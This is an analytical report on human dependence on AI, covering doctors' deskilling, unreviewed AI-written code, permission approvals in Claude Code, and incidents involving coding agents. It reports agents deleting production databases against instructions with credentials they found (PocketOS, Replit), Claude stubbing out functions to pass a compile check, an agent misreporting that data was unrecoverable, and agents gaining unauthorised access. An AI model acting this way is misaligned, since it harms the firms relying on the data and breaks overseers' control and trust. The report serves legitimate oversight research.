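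The detection rate was highest before the AI arrived, although its difference from the AI-assisted rate was not statistically significant. In the second period, the rate was higher with the AI on than off, so anyone who looked only at that period would conclude that AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups consisted of doctors whose unaided work had already worsened.

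The main weakness is that patients were randomly assigned to AI or no AI only within the second period, so other changes between the two periods could explain the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

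The centres did the extra examinations because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those centres had simply had an unusually good three months beforehand. A comparison with similar centres that had never introduced AI would have helped, because a fall there in the same months would have pointed to some other cause.

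The study also found no significant change in advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, or in cancers (six before and eight after), though it had too few cases to rule out a change. In their reply to letters about the paper, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

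| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after they stopped using the AI. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so their true detection rate afterwards could have been as low as about 23%. The AI had not improved their detection, which may mean they never relied on it much.

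The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. A doctor who waits for the software's marks one day might search less actively the next, then recover her old habits once the software has gone for good. An earlier eye-tracking study, which both teams cite, found that doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. A temporary effect would still matter immediately after the system failed, but the hospital could expect it to fade.

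A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' unaided detection rates, even while the AI remained in use. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed level. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small harmful effect.

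A letter of February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a much less comforting conclusion from the same Japanese data. In the rooms without AI, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter proposes that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a fault in how they work with the AI rather than a loss of skill. The researchers matched patients on known characteristics but did not randomise them, so patients in the rooms with and without AI may also have differed in other ways.

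### From vignettes to wards

A vignette trial doesn't directly show how large the effect would be in a hospital. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in the affected group were wrong. If each error lowered the score on that case by 28 points and an AI erred in 2.3% of cases, like the one in the pathology trial, the average loss would be about 0.6 points instead of 14. But doctors who rarely see errors may also stop looking for them, and each error would then do more damage than in the experiment.

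Treating patients on a ward differs from judging written vignettes in ways that could shift the result in either direction. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and she has a stronger reason to be careful. But she may also be tired, and she may have reasons to agree with the AI besides believing it is right. Allan Tucker of Brunel University points out in the Science Media Centre's collection that a doctor who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel safer.

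The timing of AI advice also matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used written cases. In its experiment, the AI offered suggestions during a simulated consultation, while physicians were still gathering information. A wrong suggestion at that point could affect which questions a physician asks, and so do harm before she has formed her own opinion.

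The direction of the effect probably does carry over, since it appeared with planted and natural errors, in text and images, and among both specialists and less experienced doctors.

### Ways to help doctors reject wrong advice

One remedy is to require doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but the physicians who used CORA did this and still abandoned 17 correct answers. Explanations have also worked poorly. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

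Warnings about specific cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

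The interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit. The hospital would have to run three more models on every case, and the light is itself AI advice. If all three models made the same mistake as the first, a green light could have the same effect as CORA's misleading citations.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that letting physicians check how an AI used its tools reduced both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Reading the record of that tool use takes time, however. Software can also withhold advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, in which a doctor misses a disease that is present.

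Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off to preserve doctors' unaided skills. If the AI is good, real patients seen in those periods lose its help. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that, in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose with AI among US Veterans Health Administration doctors of every skill level. Simulation does not deprive patients of the AI's help, but it takes up staff time.

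### Planting errors in ordinary work

A hospital could measure how often its own staff accept wrong AI advice by mixing into their usual work a few cases where the advice is known to be wrong. Waiting for 100 natural errors from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would take about 2,000 cases, and someone would still have to identify the errors.

The more errors the hospital plants, the more precisely it can estimate how often doctors accept bad advice. If doctors accept 4 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true acceptance rate runs from about 6% to 44%. If they accept 20 out of 100, it runs from about 13% to 29%. The hospital should also count how often doctors reject correct advice, because those who know that some recommendations are deliberately wrong may start to distrust the rest.

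No error planted in the AI's advice should reach a patient. The safest approach is to use old cases whose outcomes are known, though doctors may recognise a test and check more carefully than usual. Planting errors in live cases would be more realistic, but a second person would have to stop every error the doctor accepted before anyone acted on it. Managers could similarly test programmers who review AI-written code by inserting known bugs and removing any that the programmers miss.

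Planted errors can't show how well staff would cope without the AI. To measure this, van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Hospitals also need a record of how staff performed before the AI arrived, which they can't collect once everyone uses the AI.

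## AI-written code that grows faster than human review

Software companies record every change to their code, including who approved it and whether anyone later undid it, so they can detect a decline in human review without the special experiment a hospital would need. At one company that pushed its developers to use AI, each developer's output roughly doubled in about a year, while the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about sixfold. The usual signs of bad code did not get worse. Automated checks may have caught what reviewers would have caught, or the problems may not have surfaced yet.

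### How a code change reaches users

To change a program, a developer first edits a separate copy of the code. She then opens a *pull request*, a proposal that lists every line she added or removed. Automated tests run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague reads the proposed lines, asks for corrections if necessary, and approves the change. Somebody then merges it into the shared code, and the company later releases it to users.

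Many companies require an approval from someone other than the author before a merge. The software can confirm that a colleague clicked "approve", but not that she read the change. A reviewer may read every change when she receives three a day, but if she receives ten, she may read only those that look risky, trust the tests for the others, and approve them all. The records then show full compliance even though most of the code reached users unread. If AI wrote that code, the company has become de facto dependent on the AI.

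Some companies drop the requirement for human review instead. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." This is closer to a grant of formal authority, because the company has openly decided that no person will check the code. Most of the developers' complaints in the same study concern a less deliberate route, in which the growing number of changes leads to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. In the study's survey, using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

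### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

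In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers cutting their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a control. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Reviewers still had to deal with all the extra changes, whatever had caused them.

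If developers spend as many hours on review as before, the time available for each change falls to 1 / 2.09, or about 48% of what it was. A reviewer who used to spend 20 minutes on a change would have less than ten. The company's totals give the same figure, since it had 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers (1.5 / 3.1 ≈ 0.48). The time per line would fall further, to about 42%, because the number of lines each developer changed per month rose from 5,246 to 12,505.

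He and colleagues did not measure reviewing hours, so the 48% is what would happen if nothing else changed. Reviewers may have worked longer or read faster, and the records show that they also stopped reviewing many of the changes.

### What happened to the reviews

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human shares to the average developer's monthly output gives roughly the following.

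| What a human reviewer did | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 8.3 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| Approved without a comment | 10.6 | 20.8 | 10.2 |
| Nothing | 2.3 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| All pull requests | 21.2 | 44.3 | 23.1 |

Of the 23 extra changes a month, people commented on about one, silently approved ten and did not review the other twelve.

A careful reviewer may find nothing to correct, so a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. But the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. If she had read the additional changes as carefully as the earlier ones, and they were of similar quality, she should have commented more often. Alternatively, the AI reviewers may have already pointed out the problems, leaving her with less to add.

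Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval. Some changes therefore lacked human review because of the new policy rather than neglect, and for those the company had given its software formal authority to approve code. The policy also made the process look faster than it was. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company had caught up by sending fewer changes through careful human review, which remained slower than before.

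This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other firms may see smaller effects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate stayed steady. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people accounted for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference.

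### Why steady merge and revert rates are weak reassurance

At the company with the doubled output, the share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. The researchers also checked whether developers who made AI-written changes had to repair them more often. Within a week, these developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra bug fixes apparently reflected more activity overall rather than more mistakes to repair.

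These results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that the company could do without the missing reviews. The merge rate can stay high while the code gets worse if reviewers approve changes more readily. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, and a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The revert rate also does not account for volume. If 2% of changes are harmful, a developer who makes 44 changes a month introduces twice as many harmful ones as a developer who makes 22.

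He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8). Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old faults.

### From approving each step to monitoring

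Developers can also supervise an agent while it is still working. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's products to find out how often they do.

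According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each step beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

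The two trends fit this reading but also fit others. Some users may find the requests annoying and turn them off once they know how, a possibility that Anthropic partly acknowledges. The rise in interruptions shows that experienced users watch at least some of the time, but not that they interrupt when it matters.

Evidence that Anthropic published later suggests that asking users to approve permission requests works poorly. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while about 86% approved it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

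A user who stops approving each step may therefore give up little protection. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results in support of replacing most human approvals with an automated check. Still, the refusal rate fell within a single session, which suggests that people get used to clicking and may abandon approvals out of fatigue rather than because they have found a better way to supervise.

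People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, though some of the rejected plans may have been changes of mind. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who knew more about the task also delegated more at a time. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts may well write better instructions, but they also have more work to inspect after each one.

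In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and more often corrected it after it had finished. They did this even when "vibe coding", which means leaving all the code writing to the agent. Yet vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by humans alone. The two groups may have differed in skill and in the projects they chose, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of supervision. But users who regularly object to an agent's work can still let serious faults through.

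Researchers could test Anthropic's reading directly by inserting a harmful action into sessions that users are monitoring and counting how many users stop it in time. Timing matters because users often see an action only after it has begun. A developer can easily undo a bad edit to a saved file, but not the publication of a customer's password.

The share of sessions without manual approval has also become harder to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A session may now lack manual approval only because the user kept the default setting.

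### The share AI writes and the share nobody checks

Companies often describe their use of AI by the share of code it writes. A development lead at a supplier of airline crew-planning software put the share at 22% of production code in an interview for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026). At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an "AI-created" label by the end of the study.

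Such figures don't show how much code goes unchecked. If AI wrote 90% of that company's pull requests and people reviewed 68% of all pull requests, then at least 58% were both AI-written and reviewed by a person (90 + 68 − 100), and at most 32% were AI-written and unreviewed. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were about as likely to receive human review as other changes by the same author in the same month.

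A small share of AI-written code can also carry more risk than a large one. If one firm's AI writes 90% of its code and engineers read every line, while another's writes 22% and nobody reads any of it, the second firm is more dependent on unchecked output. That 22% might also include the code that handles payments. Published shares count different things, such as lines, characters or whole pull requests, and a pull request can be labelled AI-written even if a person rewrote half of it.

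For similar reasons, Bosch and colleagues treat the authority a company gives its AI and the human oversight it maintains as separate dimensions. They based their model on 18 interviews with senior practitioners and have not yet tested it quantitatively.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and helps developers build and test it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents several kinds of memory error that had caused repeated problems in the original. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He was the only engineer supervising the work, and he merged the result after 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest. Willison (2026) found signs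 of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic already uses it in a product.

The finished change added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour, day and night. He read many of them alongside the original, but relied mainly on a process in which one copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Much of the remaining time went into making the code run and pass Bun's tests. Bun had more than 60,000 tests on Linux, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the change only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were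 skipped.

Tests were an unusually good substitute for reading the code here because the old program already defined the right answer. The tests also existed before the translation began, and they were written in a third language, so they could run on the new version unchanged. A new payroll feature would have no old program to match and no existing tests. If an AI misunderstands a tax rule and writes both the feature and its tests, the program can pass every test and still pay people the wrong amount.

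Even with these advantages, the tests missed 19 regressions that Sumner knew of by 8 July, meaning features that had worked before the translation and then broke. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the step ran only in the developers' version. In another, the maximum number of file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. A comment next to that limit described the number as a temporary stand-in, so somebody who read it would have had a good chance of catching the mistake.

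An AI can also satisfy automated checks with the wrong solution. When Sumner told Claude to get the code to compile, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders, which compile. He noticed and changed the instructions.

The team has fixed all 19 regressions, and Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so by his account the translation was a clear improvement. Tests can replace most code reading when people have defined the correct behaviour independently of the new code, the tests cover the conditions that users will meet, and any remaining faults are easy to undo. Tests rarely cover all the conditions that matter for security, because attackers look for behaviour that nobody thought to test. After the merge, Bun's team added 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous testing with generated inputs.

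### Measuring dependence in software

A company that wants to know how far it depends on unchecked AI code could use several measures, each of which can mislead it.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Result at the company He and colleagues studied |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Counts a click as a review | Fell from 89% to 68% |
| Reading time per changed line | Simple lines need less time | No data |
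| Defects found later | Counts only the faults somebody notices | Reverts fell slightly as a share of changes |
| Output when the tool is unavailable | A short outage reveals little about a long one | No data |

Review coverage is the easiest measure to collect, and a sharp fall is a useful warning. But high coverage proves little, because it includes approvals without comments. Counting only reviews with comments would undercount real reviews and encourage people to write pointless comments.

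Reading time comes closer to what a manager wants to know, but companies seldom record it. Elapsed time is a poor substitute. AI-written changes at the company took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, but much of that time may have been waiting. Very short times are easier to interpret, because somebody who approves a 500-line change 30 seconds after opening it hasn't read it.

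Defects found later matter most to users, but they measure the quality of the code, not whether people check it. If AI reviewers caught every fault, a company could have excellent code and no human who understood it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how quickly people approve and how often they edit or reject, along with closely inspecting a sample of reviews. It also recommends planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

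The only way to find out whether people could replace the tool is to have them work without it. Before the surge, developers at the company made about 21 changes a month. If they could still make 21 without AI, the company would lose its gains when it lost the tool but be no worse off than in early 2025. If they made only 12, they would have lost skills or be struggling with unfamiliar code. Bun's team may find it easier to work without AI, because Sumner kept the translation close to the original and says that anyone who understands the old code can understand the new. A company whose AI wrote a program from scratch wouldn't have this advantage.

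Monthly output still doesn't measure dependence when it is most dangerous, which is when a running system fails and the AI is unavailable. A company could rehearse this by giving engineers an AI-written component with a known fault, switching off their AI tools and timing the repair. If the repair took two days and the company could tolerate only a two-hour outage, the component would be critical, however few defects it had produced so far.

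## The PocketOS deletion and credentials that allow too much

Tests and reviewers can stop a faulty code change before it reaches users, but they get no chance to intervene when an agent acts directly on a running system. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments, deleted the company's live database with a single command. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the company did not depend on the agent. It had found a token, a string of characters that works like a password between programs, which allowed far more than the person who created it knew.

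### Nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. PocketOS used the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he published the next day.

By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the software for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, where a login or key did not match the one the system required. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a block of stored data. It needed a token to do so, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.

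The agent used the token to send Railway one request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out immediately without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers were using. The deletion also removed the volume's backups, and all this took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April.

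Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later they still could not tell him whether they could recover the data. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

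When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science cautions that language models produce such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation. The reply fits the events, but it is weak evidence of why the model deleted the volume.

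### Where the accounts conflict

The credential was probably a Railway token. Crane's account and Railway's own, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, both identify it as one, and both include the same command, addressed to Railway. Some reports describe a different credential and are therefore probably wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and a legal commentary on Mondaq describes a password that worked across all systems.

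Reports also conflict on whether PocketOS got its data back. Techzine states that the company could not fully recover its data from the previous few months. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss". Both accounts match the situation when Crane wrote his first post. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The recovery is well supported because both parties confirmed it, but the claim that it included every record comes from Railway.

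Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups "look unavailable", whereas Crane believed it had erased them. According to Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway now also delays deleting backups, which suggests that the problem went beyond how the website displayed them.

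The two men also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed. An account token works everywhere the user has access, a workspace token works in one team's area, and a project token works in one project and can be limited to a single environment. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest of the three. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

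Both could be right, because Railway's tokens differ in where they work, while Crane wanted to limit what a token can do. If his web addresses belonged to the live service, a token for managing them would have to work in production. Abdelwahab's description doesn't suggest that a production token could be limited to changing web addresses and blocked from deleting volumes. Even the narrowest token might therefore have left the main database exposed.

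### Why access alone made the agent critical

The agent had no formal authority to delete the volume. Its task was in staging, and instructions from both Cursor and PocketOS warned it against destructive commands that nobody had requested. But those instructions were only text for the model to follow. Railway's servers checked the token and found it valid.

PocketOS did not depend on the agent either. If Cursor had been offline that Friday, a developer could presumably have fixed the staging problem by hand or left it until Monday. The rental firms did depend on PocketOS, and Crane writes that some cannot operate without it. The token allowed the agent to delete the database, and the deletion did so much harm because the firms relied on that database.

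The Mondaq commentary faults the company's setup for not requiring a person to approve destructive commands. Such a requirement might have helped, although most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when one appeared. Leaving one routine task unsupervised also doesn't mean that a company can't manage without the agent.

On Friday morning, probably nobody would have said the agent could delete the production database, because nobody had given it the token. But an agent's operational access includes every working credential it can find, so a list of its deliberately assigned permissions may leave out much of its access. To measure that access, a company would have to search every file the agent can read for credentials and check what each one permits.

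### How permissions pile up

Permissions tend to accumulate even if everybody involved is sensible, because nobody notices an unnecessary permission in normal use and removing it might break something.

Tokens often grant broad access from the start, because the person creating one may not know exactly what the job needs, or the website may not offer a narrower choice. They also keep working after the job is done. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. Suppose a company changes its web addresses once a month and needs an hour each time. A permanent token works for all 8,760 hours of the year, while twelve tokens that each expire after an hour would work for 12 hours, or about 0.14% of the year. An agent that found an expired token in an old file could not use it.

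Developers leave tokens in files because their programs need them, and may forget about them once the work is done. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account inherits her permissions, including access to those files, without anybody deciding that it should. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents reach data and services through access controls designed for people and ordinary software.

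The same paper observes that excess permissions persist because the people who hold them rarely use most of them. An engineer who could delete the live database may go ten years without considering it. If she gives the same permissions to an agent that tries one solution after another, they may quickly become dangerous. At PocketOS, the agent apparently looked for a workaround because a credential did not work. Refusing an agent's request may not be enough to stop it if it can reach other credentials.

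People's experience with an agent also affects what they let it do. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users still grant too many permissions, and become less willing to grant them after an agent makes mistakes. Good performance probably makes users more willing, which could lead them to gradually give more access to an agent that has worked well for months.

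The study proposes having software predict which permissions each user would grant. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate, which would still leave about 56 wrong in every 1,000. Even correct predictions reproduce the user's own choices, so if a user habitually grants too much, the software will too.

### Measuring unused permissions

The gap between permissions granted and permissions used is easy to define. If a credential grants *G* permissions and its holder uses *U* of them over some period, the unused share is

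1 − *U* / *G*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a token permits 200 operations and its owner uses only two, adding and removing a web address. The unused share is 1 − 2/200, or 99%.

This measure needs care because an unused permission may still be necessary. A company may go years without using its right to restore a backup, then need it urgently. Using a permission also does not prove that the task required it. A log of PocketOS's token would show that the agent used its power to delete volumes, so software that removed only unused permissions would have kept that one. Comparing what a credential permits with what the task requires is better, though somebody must then decide what those requirements are.

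A simple count also gives permission to read a file the same weight as permission to destroy a database. *Ajar* (2026) instead weights each unnecessary action by the harm it could do.

| Action the task does not need | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reading or drafting something within the user's own area | 1 |
| A reversible action that affects somebody else | 3 |
| An irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
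| An irreversible action that affects somebody else, or money | 27 |

*Ajar* tests a defence by calculating the share of unnecessary actions the defence still allows, using these weights for harm. Suppose an agent has 18 permissions it does not need: ten of the first kind, four of the second and two each of the third and fourth. Their total weight is 10 + 12 + 18 + 54 = 94. Two defences would then compare as follows.

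| Defence | Unnecessary permissions left | Weighted share left |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the ten harmless ones | 8 of 18 (44%) | 84 of 94 (89%) |
| Blocks the two most dangerous ones | 16 of 18 (89%) | 40 of 94 (43%) |

The first defence looks about twice as good as the second by the simple count, but about half as good by the weighted measure. The researchers chose the weights themselves rather than deriving them from data on real losses, so the exact percentages mean little. But a company that reports removing half its unnecessary permissions should also report which ones it removed.

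Published measurements suggest that excess permissions are common, though several of them concern computing in general. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one company's analysis in which people and programs used only 1% of their cloud permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed, though that percentage doesn't measure how many excess permissions each workflow had.

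In another study it cites, researchers gave 11 AI agents a choice of tools in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with excessive permissions in more than 30% of cases, even though one with fewer permissions would have done the job. Excessive access can therefore result from an agent's own choice of tools as well as from the decisions of the people who grant permissions.

*SkillScope* (2026) examined agent "skills", packages of instructions and code that users download to teach an agent a task. Its published figures imply that about 6,590 skills contained over-privileged behaviour, and a third of these were in the general tools category. Most of this behaviour came from the skills' plain-language instructions, so a security scanner that inspected only the code would miss much of it.

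In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point suggests that many more incidents like PocketOS's are happening quietly. He may be right, since companies have little reason to publicise their accidents, but he gives no figures and his employer sells protection against such incidents. The 1% figure for cloud permissions also comes from a vendor. Both claims are useful as leads that independent researchers could check.

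Incident counts can include outdated records. The OECD entry on PocketOS still lists a significant loss of data, although both parties later said the data had been recovered. Even an accurate count would not show how often agents cause accidents without an estimate of how many agents work with similar permissions.

### Replit, Kiro and disputes over blame

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was testing the product. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything, but as at PocketOS, the instruction left the agent able to make changes.

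The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, as Jack Vanlightly recounts on his blog. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. People dealing with such an accident should check the backups themselves, or ask the company that hosts them.

An outage at Amazon led to a dispute over whether AI was to blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service the previous December had followed changes made by Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, which had deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that the interruption had affected only one service in one region.

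Even if Amazon's account is correct, the agent had inherited the kind of permissions that make an agent critical. A person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, which supports Amazon's view that the controls were at fault. But an agent can propose and carry out such a change much faster, and the engineer may not expect it to. Whether the cause is called "user error" or "AI error" matters more for Amazon's reputation than for the repair, which starts with narrower permissions either way.

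Agents can also affect companies other than the one running them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### Forty-eight hours to undo a deletion

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds. When a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers, the deletion took effect immediately. Software developers had relied on this immediacy in their automated scripts for years. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to these direct requests.

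The technique is called soft deletion. The system marks the data as deleted and stops using it, but keeps it until the window closes. If PocketOS had been able to undo the deletion, Crane could have done so as soon as he noticed it on Friday afternoon. Instead, his customers had an outage of more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

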